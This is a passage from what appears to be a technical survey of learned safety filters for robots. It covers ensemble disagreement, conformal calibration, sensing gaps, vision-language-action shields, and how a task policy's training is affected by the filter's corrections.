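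Seo and colleagues set $u_{\max}$ using conformal prediction, which turns held-out examples into a threshold with a known error rate. They run the ensemble on *N* recorded trajectories that it did not train on. Each trajectory's score is the level that the ensemble's disagreement exceeds in only a small, fixed share of steps. $u_{\max}$ is the score with rank ⌈(1 − α)(*N* + 1)⌉, counted from the lowest. With 100 trajectories and α = 0.05, that is the 96th. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent chance of scoring no higher. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the ensemble will detect unfamiliar data.

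In one test, all 1,000 training runs of a simulated car avoided the forbidden area, so the hazard was unfamiliar. UNISafe's critic correctly classified 93 per cent of the safe states and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. When $u_{\max}$ was raised by 0.3, the critic identified only 43 per cent of the unsafe states. Seo and colleagues also tried a detector that checks only whether the predicted latent state looks familiar. The resulting critic identified 56 per cent of the unsafe states, because a wrong prediction often looks like a familiar state.

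They then moved to a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with the top block landing on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not completed | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
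| UNISafe without the subtraction of randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often. The 3,000 training runs came from the same task policy, so this task mostly tests states near the edge of the data. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a physical arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. UNISafe again failed less often than the latent filter.

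Something that looks new need not trigger the filter. *UNISafe* (Seo and Nakamura, 2025) explains that blocks in new colours are acceptable as long as the model still predicts reliably. By contrast, the filter of Nakamura and colleagues failed on M&M's bags that apparently looked familiar but behaved in unfamiliar ways.

### Does disagreement rise where the model is wrong?

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this for the type of world model used in Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks with five training runs each. They used the model to simulate 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar states, then executed the same actions in the true environment and compared the body positions.

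When simulated runs began in unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks started high, as it should. It then quickly fell to the level seen in familiar states, even though the predictions had drifted away from the true positions. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which simulated runs drift back toward states that were common in training, whatever the real system would do. The networks agree again once the runs reach those states. The world model also overestimated rewards in these runs, probably because the common states were mostly ones in which a trained agent does well.

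This can cause a shield that simulates the future to miss hazards, because the later part of a simulation looks both safe and familiar. UNISafe has some protection because its reachability value keeps the worst margin along the path, so a single step with high disagreement is enough to rule out a route, even if disagreement falls afterwards. An error that builds up over many steps would still get through if disagreement stayed below the limit at every step. Berger and colleagues observed such a build-up from familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

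Their experiment cannot show whether disagreement is high in every unfamiliar state, because they chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement in a Dreamer model ranked predictions by their error only near the training data and became less reliable farther away. A modified score that also accounted for the training data's coverage made the ranking worse in both transfer tests, while the models' disagreement alone remained somewhat informative.

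Vakalis also found errors that have little to do with unfamiliarity. Three world models of another design captured a simulated running robot's current speed, but their predictions of how an action would change that speed five steps later were less accurate than assuming no effect. Five models of a further design did not fail so badly. A shield has to compare the effects of actions, so it needs the ability the three models lacked.

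Changed dynamics are even harder for an ensemble to detect. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that drives 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it did in the training data. The disagreement score was about the same inside the zone as outside, and it stayed below the limit until the car crashed. The networks computed the score from the latent state and the action, and both looked familiar. Adding more networks will not help if neither input reveals the change.

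In a second simulation by Cao and Bansal, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Here UNISafe had the opposite problem. Its ensemble disagreed so often that the filter kept intervening and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement was common because the images, actions and contacts in this task varied so much. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when they disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, but it left many runs unfinished.

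### Learning from observed prediction errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter waits to see how wrong the world model was. At each step, it does the following:

1. Compute the current latent state from the new image and measure its distance from the latent state that the model had predicted.
2. From the errors so far, choose a radius that would have covered most of them.
3. Predict the next latent state under the proposed action, and search within that radius around it for the state with the lowest safety value.
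4. Intervene if this lowest value is at or below the threshold.

If the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary latent filter. As the prediction errors grow, the radius grows too, and the filter accounts for worse possible outcomes.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Designers choose a target α for the share of errors that may exceed it. At time *t*, the radius is the level below which a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past errors lie, and after each new error the program updates

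$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so the radius starts from the 80th percentile of the errors. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which moves the radius to the 84th percentile. An error within the radius raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.01. Four such steps balance one miss, and over time about one error in five exceeds the radius.

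After five misses in a row, $\alpha_t$ reaches 0 and the radius becomes infinite. Every action would then look unsafe, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value $q_{\max}$. They calibrate this cap on recorded trajectories, much as Seo and colleagues set $u_{\max}$. The filter also uses the cap at the start, when it has few errors from which to estimate the radius.

The cap affects the guarantee. Without it, the long-run share of misses approaches α for any sequence of errors, even in a changing environment, but only because the radius can become infinite. With it, Cao and Bansal prove that over *T* steps the share of errors outside the radius is at most

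$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha) + \lambda}{\lambda T}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. The two new constants are tolerances from the calibration of the cap. With the settings of the globe task, 0.1 and 0.05, the limit for a run of 200 steps is 38.5 per cent. That is loose, and it applies to prediction errors, not violations. The misses could all fall on the steps when the arm is next to the vase.

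The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs are statistically interchangeable. A changed environment can break this assumption. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break it too, if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

The experiments are more encouraging. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. ACoFi, an earlier filter that adapts its threshold to how inconsistent the critic is with its own training target, did not react in time. Its critic had learned from the same faulty world model, so the critic and the model were consistent with each other even though both were wrong.

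Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a physical arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Half of the recordings had originally ended in failure. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failed recordings, while ACoFi and the plain latent filter rescued few. When images reached the world model ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the new filter rescued twice as many as the best of the others. The extra search raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still fast enough for this robot.

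This method needs a reliable encoder. It measures the error as the distance between a prediction and the encoder's output, so the error can stay small if the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to a familiar latent state, or maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses unfamiliar sensor readings more directly, with a margin for perception error that adapts to how uncertain the perception system is.

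Even with a good encoder, the critic's values come from the old dynamics. Searching a wider radius allows for errors in the predicted next state, but the critic may misjudge every state within that radius. In the slippery zone, the extra caution was enough to compensate. The filter is also reactive, so it may intervene too late if the first slip sends the car over a cliff.

### Tightening the filter when the task policy is unsure

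*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) adjusts the filter to the task policy instead of the world model, making it lenient where the task policy is likely to be competent and strict elsewhere. Borquez and Fisac tested the filter in simulated races of small autonomous cars. The task policy steered using laser scans and had been trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The test tracks had sharp corners, including right turns.

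The filter keeps track of the clearance *h* that the car would have if it braked now, with the wheels straight or fully turned to either side. It requires that

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

and picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies this condition. With a clearance of 1 metre and γ = 0.08, the car must still have 92 centimetres after the next step. With γ = 0.55, 45 centimetres are enough.

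Confidence determines γ within this range. To estimate confidence, Borquez and Fisac train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar scans poorly, so a large reconstruction error counts as low confidence and makes the filter stricter.

The clearance calculation uses the simulator's own equations of motion, so the filter itself is not learned. To make its model wrong, Borquez and Fisac lowered the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without informing the filter. Each entry below covers 60 laps:

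| Filter | Laps completed, normal friction | Lap time | Laps completed, low friction | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | – |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 31.3 s |
| Always lenient (γ = 0.55) | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 30.8 s |

The filter set by confidence was as safe as the strict one. At normal friction, it was about as fast as the lenient one, and on the slippery track it was half a second per lap faster than the strict one.

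The method works beyond the filter's assumptions only if the task policy's confidence is low where the filter's model is wrong, as Borquez and Fisac state. Their autoencoder cannot detect friction. Its confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was new, and those corners are also where low friction matters most. On a wet but familiar track, confidence would presumably stay high and γ would stay near 0.55, the setting at which the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. Borquez and Fisac did not test that combination, and they describe their results as preliminary.

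### When interventions disturb the task policy

A shield can itself create unfamiliar states, because an intervention may leave the robot somewhere the task policy would never have gone on its own and has not learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in vision-language-action models, which are large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The models learned from human demonstrations to put a sponge into a basket and to close a drawer. In the tests, an obstacle blocked the direct path.

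The filter locates the obstacle in the camera image, encloses it and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, and keeps the ellipsoids apart. Since it calculates the danger from geometry, safety did not suffer in unfamiliar positions, but task success often did. The table shows how often each model finished its task in 20 runs, including runs with collisions:

| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied demonstrations |
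|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The filter eliminated collisions, which had occurred in every run without it. But with the filter, π0.5 finished its task in only one of 20 runs. GR00T N1.5 did better than π0.5 and finished the sponge task slightly more often with the filter than without it, so the size of the effect on task completion depends on the task policy. Cao and Bansal saw a similar problem in the globe task, where many runs with their filter were left unfinished because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

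A filter that only slows the robot down along its planned path would avoid the problem, but the robot would never arrive if that path were blocked. Huang and colleagues instead vary the demonstrations. For the last column of the table, they kept 50 ordinary demonstrations and replaced the other 150 with 150 in which the robot reached its goal by curved or sideways paths, with no obstacles in the way.

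There is a short proof that mixing in varied demonstrations brings the training data as a whole closer to the states that occur under the filter, if the varied demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones are. Suppose the distance, measured as total variation, is 0.8 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.4 for varied ones. If three-quarters of the data are varied, the distance for the mixture is at most 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Nobody can check in advance whether the varied demonstrations are closer, because the states that occur under the filter depend on the finished policy.

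Demonstrations of the robot going around a blocking obstacle helped even more in most cases, with up to 90 per cent success in the drawer task. When obstacles had new sizes, types or positions, both kinds of varied data outperformed ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points, and the filter still prevented every collision.

When a learned shield intervenes, it can move the robot to a state that is unfamiliar to both the critic and the task policy. The shield then has to correct worse proposals from the policy using less reliable scores from the critic. Training the policy on varied demonstrations does not remove the need for a safety filter. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of runs after training on curved and sideways paths, and in 65 per cent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles,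 these figures dropped to 50 and 35 per cent.

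## Hazards the shield cannot see or cannot avoid

A shield can also fail in states that its training data cover well. The latent state may leave out what makes a situation dangerous. Even when the shield detects a danger, it may fail to choose an action that avoids it. Users may also decide after training that the robot must avoid something new.

### Two situations, one latent state

Suppose clear ice sometimes covers the ledge, and the camera image doesn't show it. The robot falls from the shortcut with probability 0.5 on ice and 0.02 on dry stone, and the risk threshold is 0.1. The shield should block the shortcut on ice and allow it on dry stone. But the encoder maps both situations to the same latent state, so the safety critic has to give them the same score.

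With enough data, that score settles at the average risk. If the ledge is icy one day in ten, the average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068, and the shield allows the shortcut even on ice. If the ledge is icy on half of all days, the average rises to 0.26, and the shield blocks the shortcut even on dry stone.

Moving the threshold only trades missed hazards for needless interventions, or the reverse. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either, because a shield that blocks the shortcut 70 per cent of the time on both icy and dry surfaces misses the hazard on 30 per cent of icy days and intervenes needlessly on 70 per cent of dry ones. More data would make the average more accurate, but the shield still couldn't distinguish icy days from dry ones.

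Memory can help if the hidden danger leaves some trace. If the wheels slip a little on the way to the ledge, a latent state that includes earlier images could reveal the ice. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which no such trace exists. In a simplified version, the state consists of two numbers, *p* and *q*, and the encoder keeps only *p*:

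$$\dot{p} = 0, \qquad \dot{q} = q, \qquad h = 1 - p - q$$

The dots denote rates of change, so *p* stays constant while *q* grows in proportion to its own size. The safety margin is *h*. If *p* and *q* both start at 0, the margin stays at 1 forever, but if *q* starts at 0.01, the margin turns negative after 4.6 seconds. The latent state is identical in both cases at all times, and the world model predicts it perfectly. Mootz and colleagues prove that no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish the two cases. Neither of the warning signs from the previous section, disagreement between networks and observed prediction errors, can therefore distinguish them.

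A guarantee is still possible if the hidden quantity can do only limited harm. The fiber of a latent state is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to it. On each fiber, one picks a reference state and measures how far the margin can fall below its value there:

$$D = \sup_{s}\,\left[h(s_{\text{ref}}) - h(s)\right]$$

Here *s* ranges over the states on the fiber that the system can reach. This drop is called the fiber defect. If *q* could only vary between 0 and 0.3, with *q* = 0 as the reference, *D* would be 0.3. With an exact world model, a shield that kept its computed margin at 0.3 or more would then be safe, but too cautious whenever *q* was near 0. Errors in the world model require a further margin. For learned encoders of a cart-pole, the fiber defect indicated which encoders gave a useful guarantee, while the size of the model error did not.

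### Overheating that the camera misses

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested what latent reachability filters do when a camera can't show the hazard in time. In their simulation, a car heats up on a hot plate and burns if it gets too hot. An infrared camera shows the heat at all times, while an ordinary colour camera shows a burn only after the car has left the plate. With both cameras, the recovery policy drove a cool car off the plate in time. With the colour camera alone, the policy kept the car on the plate, where it went on heating, because burns never appeared in the images while a car was there.

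The physical version used a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The training data were 140 runs in which a person steered the arm, with labels from the infrared images. Kim and colleagues ran each of three shields 20 times:

- With colour images only, the arm lifted the pan in 15 per cent of runs.
- With colour and infrared images, it lifted the pan consistently, usually just before the wax reached the limit.
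- With colour images only, but a world model that had learned to reconstruct infrared images during training, it lifted the pan every time, though often earlier than necessary.

The colour-only shield tended to intervene early, so late detection does not explain the 15 per cent. The missing information damaged the recovery policy more than the monitor. After the shield intervened, the recovery policy left the pan where it was, because it had learned from the shield's world model that lifting the pan led to overheating.

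Training on infrared images cannot add information to a colour image. But the latent state also carries memory, and the model learned from the infrared images how heat changes over time and with the robot's movements. The third shield therefore used the right movement even though it could not detect exactly when the wax was about to overheat.

Designers would like to know beforehand whether a sensor is good enough. Classification accuracy can be misleading here. In the simulation, a simple classifier labelled 86 per cent of colour images correctly and 98 per cent of infrared ones, which makes the colour camera look adequate. But accuracy is easily high when most states are safe. Kim and colleagues instead estimate what share of the uncertainty about the safety label *Y* an observation *X* removes:

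$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is its entropy once the observation is known. The colour images removed about 18 per cent of the label's entropy, and the infrared images removed about 91 per cent.

In another task, a robot handles an opaque bottle, and the camera cannot show whether there is rice inside. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the shield's threshold so that the chance of accepting a movement that causes a spill is at most 12 per cent. The shield could accept movements with a predicted spill probability of up to 0.24 when the robot had a touch sensor, but only up to 0.02 with the camera alone. Calibration can limit how often a shield with poor sensing misses a hazard, but it makes the shield much stricter.

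### How much caution a latent state forces

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) estimates this conservatism from recorded transitions labeled safe or unsafe. It groups similar transitions into cells because two transitions almost never have exactly the same latent state and action. Its measure, the overlap, is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

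Suppose there are 100 safe transitions in three cells. The first cell holds 60 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, the second holds 30 safe and 5 unsafe, and the third holds 10 safe and 1 unsafe. Forty of the safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 40 per cent. A filter that makes a single decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to catch every unsafe transition, so it refuses at least 40 safe ones. The general proof requires only this lower bound.

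Real filters use a trained classifier that can distinguish transitions within a cell, so the overlap does not limit them directly. It also depends on the size of the cells. It is meant for comparing latent states at the same resolution, and Mootz and colleagues use it to compare three places where the safety labels can enter:

- A classifier learns from the labels on top of a finished world model.
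- The labels become part of the world model's own training, so the planner and the filter share a latent state that should reflect safety.
- A separate encoder learns from the labels alone and serves only the filter.

They built all three for a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera image. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during five pushes or while it brakes afterwards. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazards:

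| | Labels on top | Labels in the world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best on every measure in the table. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended with the ball touching a wall fell from 37 to 6 per cent. The other two filters reduced that share to 1 per cent or less, but mainly because they stopped the ball so often.

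Mootz and colleagues also tested for the dilemma of the icy ledge, using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the finished world model treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was in the images, but the encoder had dropped it. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes of 86 per cent of the pairs.

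A shield calibrated to limit its average miss rate can still miss most hazards of one type. In the table, all three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15 per cent of those that the block caused.

The refusals reflect more than lost information. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the true positions, including that of the block, it refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. Its input was complete, so part of the separate encoder's advantage must come from presenting the information in a form that the classifier can use easily. The comparison also covers only one maze and one world model. The labels had a single fixed weight in the world model's training, and a higher weight might have worked better. The separate encoder could find the block, but it cannot recover information that the sensors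 never recorded, such as the temperature of wax in a colour image.

### Recognizing danger and choosing a safe action

A shield that detects a hazard still has to find an action that avoids it. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, studies this step with vision-language-action models in simulated household tasks. These models act partly at random, so a shield can sample several proposals and pick one. Each proposal covers half a second of movement. An episode counts as unsafe if, for example, the arm presses too hard, tilts what it carries too far or moves an off-limits object by more than 5 millimetres.

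Bolla first gave the shield an exact copy of the simulator as its world model. The shield simulates the first proposal and lets the robot execute it if it finds no violations. Otherwise it simulates 15 more and picks the one with the fewest violations. If every proposal is unsafe, it also tries two fallback movements: lifting the arm, and lifting it while moving away from the nearest object.

This shield raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of task policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the share rose from 70.5 to 94 per cent for the model π0.5, while task success fell from 88 to 83 per cent. No physical robot could use the shield, because it needs the exact state of every object. The check also took 5 to 8 seconds when the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot moves for only a quarter of a second between decisions.

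Bolla then trained six safety critics on 46,202 decisions, for which the simulator had labelled each of the 16 proposals. Five of the critics received the proposed action as input. Given one dangerous and one safe case from anywhere in the test data, these five ranked the pair correctly 78 to 86 per cent of the time. When both proposals came from the same decision, their accuracy fell to 55 to 56 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The sixth critic, which received no information about the action, recognized dangerous cases as well as the best of the others.

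A critic can score well in the usual test by learning only whether the surroundings are dangerous. For example, a critic that gives every movement next to a vase a risk of 0.6 and every movement over an empty table 0.05 separates the two situations perfectly, but cannot identify which movement avoids damaging the vase. One likely reason for this weakness is that only 1,641 of the training decisions had both safe and unsafe proposals, and a critic can learn to choose between proposals only from such decisions. When the first proposal was unsafe but a safe one existed, the best critic picked a safe one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a random choice.

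Learned world models did no better. One that predicted object positions ranked proposals correctly 57 per cent of the time, and one that predicted image features did so about 45 per cent of the time. A video model's predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 millimetres, compared with 5.8 millimetres for assuming that nothing would move.

Even the exact simulator chose badly when it started from slightly wrong object positions. In recorded decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, a median error of 2.35 millimetres barely affected its ability to detect unsafe proposals. But when a safe proposal existed, it chose one only 61 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent without the error. A random choice would have been safe 28 per cent of the time. When the shield controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 per cent of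 the safety gain on these tasks and 34 per cent on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss came from the test for moved objects, which cannot register a new violation if an object already appears to be more than 5 millimetres from where it started.

The median error also does not reflect the errors that matter most. A network that read object positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres on objects the robot should leave alone, but one reading in ten was off by 3.4 millimetres or more. Its errors were larger on objects the robot had to handle. The gain in safe episodes was 6.5 percentage points smaller with this network than with artificial noise of about the same median error.

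On both sets of tasks, when π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, there was no safe one even among 64 proposals in more than 40 per cent of cases. The proposals resemble each other, so drawing more rarely helps. In 106 decisions where all 16 proposals were unsafe, a new batch contained a safe one in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent when the arm was held still first.

Bolla also tested the two parts of the shield separately with π0.5. Without the fallback movements, the share of safe episodes was 5.8 points lower on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points lower on LIBERO-10. With the fallbacks but no choice among the other proposals, it was only 0.8 and 3.5 points lower, differences that could be due to chance. This favors a separate recovery policy, as in Recovery RL, over a filter that searches only the task policy's own proposals. The critics' poor ranking is also less damaging when the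 shield has good fallbacks, because it then has far fewer options to compare. But the shield in this test used the exact simulator to check whether a fallback was better than the proposed action, and it is not yet known whether a learned critic could do the same.

### Changing the constraint after training

All the latent filters so far use a fixed definition of failure, which their classifier learned from labelled images. A robot that sweeps a table might have to keep objects out of one corner today and out of another tomorrow. With a fixed filter, each change would require new labels and retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot an image of what it must avoid.

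The encoder turns this image into a latent state $x_c$. A small network *g*, the projector, then maps both $x_c$ and the robot's current latent state *x* to vectors, and the safety margin is the negative of their similarity:

$$\ell(x; x_c) = -\text{sim}\big(g(x),\, g(x_c)\big)$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The margin is lower when the current situation is closer to the forbidden one. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ.

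Training uses the same reachability equation as the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, except that the critic and the recovery policy also receive $x_c$. Each simulated run uses a random image from the world model's training data as the hazard, so the critic learns to treat any such image as one.

The designers use conformal prediction to set δ from pairs of images that people regard as similar. They can change δ later without retraining, because subtracting a constant from every margin lowers every value by that amount. In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated one filter for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

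With the 0.5-metre circle, AnySafe's recovery policy kept the car safe for 92.4 per cent of the starting points where safety was possible. A latent filter trained for a single hazard achieved 90.8 per cent, so AnySafe's flexibility did not make recovery worse. However, its critic classified about 8 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4 per cent for the single-hazard filter. A single-hazard filter that used the similarity measure also missed 8 per cent, which suggests that the extra errors come from measuring similarity rather than from handling many hazards.

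The filter needs the projector, but the projector also discards useful information. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the world model's latent states directly, without the projector, safety fell to 83.6 per cent, because two images can resemble each other in ways unrelated to the hazard. When they computed the whole filter from projected states, safety fell to 50.4 per cent. They had trained the projector to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading, which a filter needs to tell whether the car is driving toward the hazard or away from it.

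A physical robot arm that swept chocolates across a table replayed 30 recorded movements that brought the chocolates close to a forbidden region. With AnySafe, the chocolates came closer than the allowed distance in fewer than 2 per cent of the measurements. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse because many of the forbidden regions did not match any of the three trained regions. When the forbidden region lay between two of the trained ones, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

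Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's image resembles something in the world model's training data. The projector also needs detailed labels, in this case the pixel positions of the chocolates in 300 recorded runs, and those labels determine what an image can specify. With a projector trained on positions, a picture of a spilled cup would presumably mark the cup's location as unsafe, not the spilling.

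*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a reachability critic and a recovery policy that receive the constraint in words, so a user can state directly which aspect matters. The filters reduced violations in tasks that involved moving objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks. They transferred only partly to new constraints, even though these were of the same types as those in training.

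## What a task policy learns while a shield corrects it

The task policy keeps learning while the shield corrects it, and each correction becomes part of its training data. What it learns from a correction depends on whether the program stores the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed.

### The environment behind the shield

Because the shield replaces some proposals, the policy's actions no longer have their usual effects. Thananjeyan and colleagues write the altered dynamics as

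$$P_{\text{shield}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon \\ P(s' \mid s,\pi_{\text{rec}}(s)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *P*(*s'* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the real environment moves from *s* to *s'* after action *a*. The reward changes in the same way, since it depends on the executed action. At the ledge, behind an accurate shield, the shortcut and the detour become two names for one route.

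If the safety critic and the recovery policy stopped changing after pretraining, this altered environment would be fixed. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that any improvement in the task policy there would then also improve the shielded policy in the real environment. In Recovery RL, however, the altered environment keeps changing, even within an episode.

### Three ways to record a correction

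An action's value is the return the agent can expect after taking it, and the task policy learns to prefer the actions with the highest values. Suppose the robot proposes the shortcut, but the shield intervenes and the robot takes the detour, earning 7. The program can store the executed action, as "detour, 7". It can instead store the proposed action, as "shortcut, 7", which is called action relabelling. It can also store the proposed action with an intervention penalty subtracted, so a penalty of 2 gives "shortcut, 5".

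After many visits, and without discounting, the learned values are:

| Training at the ledge | Shortcut | Detour | Route the policy proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 8 | 7 | Shortcut |
| Executed action stored | no data | 7 | Unpredictable |
| Proposed action stored, recovery worth 7 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Proposed action stored, recovery worth 6 | 6 | 7 | Detour |
| Proposed action stored, recovery worth 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 | Shortcut |
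| Proposed action stored, recovery worth 7, penalty of 2 | 5 | 7 | Detour |
| Second ledge, where the critic misses the danger | 8 | 7 | Shortcut |

### Storing the executed action

Training on records of executed actions looks like the natural choice because every record accurately describes the real environment. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what several standard algorithms learn from such records. One of these algorithms, Q-learning, updates the value of an action from the reward and the highest value available in the next state. Langlois and Everitt prove that its values converge to those of the environment without a shield, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. The resulting policy does not account for the shield, so it proposes the shortcut.

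A shield that always blocks the shortcut violates that condition. No record contains the shortcut, so a neural network has to extrapolate its value from other states and actions, and could estimate 9 or 2. Proposing the shortcut again does not correct the estimate, because the program only stores another record of the detour. If the agent first practises without a shield, as in the schedule of He and colleagues, it collects records of the shortcut, and these push the estimate toward 8.

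A wrong value at the ledge also distorts earlier decisions. Suppose a third route avoids the ledge and is worth 7.5. If the shortcut is valued at 8, Q-learning also values approaching the ledge at 8, so the robot goes there, the shield sends it on the detour, and it earns 7. Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates from the next action instead of the best available one. If it uses the executed action, it values approaching the ledge at 7, and the robot takes the third route. But the robot would still propose the shortcut if it were at the ledge. Langlois and Everitt show that this version of Sarsa accounts for corrections to later actions but not to the current one.

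When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling from Recovery RL in the block-lifting task, storing only executed actions, the agent rarely succeeded. They explain that the task policy cannot connect its proposed action with what happened next, so it may keep proposing the same unsafe action. The recovery policy then keeps taking over, and it is not trained to lift the block. The ablation measures performance with the shield active, so it does not show whether relabelling makes the task policy itself more cautious.

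### Storing the proposed action

With relabelling, the learner has plenty of data on the shortcut, and in all of it the shortcut is worth 7. The learned values now describe the altered environment correctly, so nothing discourages the policy from proposing the shortcut. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their task policy with soft actor-critic, which rewards some randomness. Given two equally good actions, such a policy would propose each half the time. Without the shield, it would fall on one in ten visits to the ledge.

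The same thing happens with continuous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that execute the safe action closest to the proposed one. If a filter limits a steering command to 0.3, proposals of 0.4 and 1.0 both become 0.3 and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and they prove that all proposals the filter maps to the same action have the same value. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the value estimate. Here the estimate is flat in the direction that leads back to the safe actions, so the policy gets no signal to move that way.

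One experiment illustrates the effect with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in a single fixed state. Without a filter, the policy learned the best action, which was also safe, after 50 updates. With the filter, the policy settled on an unsafe action, and even the corrected version was not the best action. Aliasing can therefore also reduce the shielded policy's performance.

One could instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and compute how each proposal affects the executed action. But if the filter changes proposals of 0.4 and 0.41 to the same action, 0.3, the computed effect is zero. In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm in this arrangement than in the other, but with suitable remedies this arrangement performed as well or better. They also note that an inaccurate value estimate may help because its errors give the flat region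 some slope, but nothing ensures that this slope points toward safety.

The two routes at the ledge tie only if the recovery policy does exactly as well as the detour. If the recovery policy instead brakes hard and backs away first, so that a correction is worth only 6, the task policy learns to slightly prefer the detour, even though it gets no explicit information about the danger.

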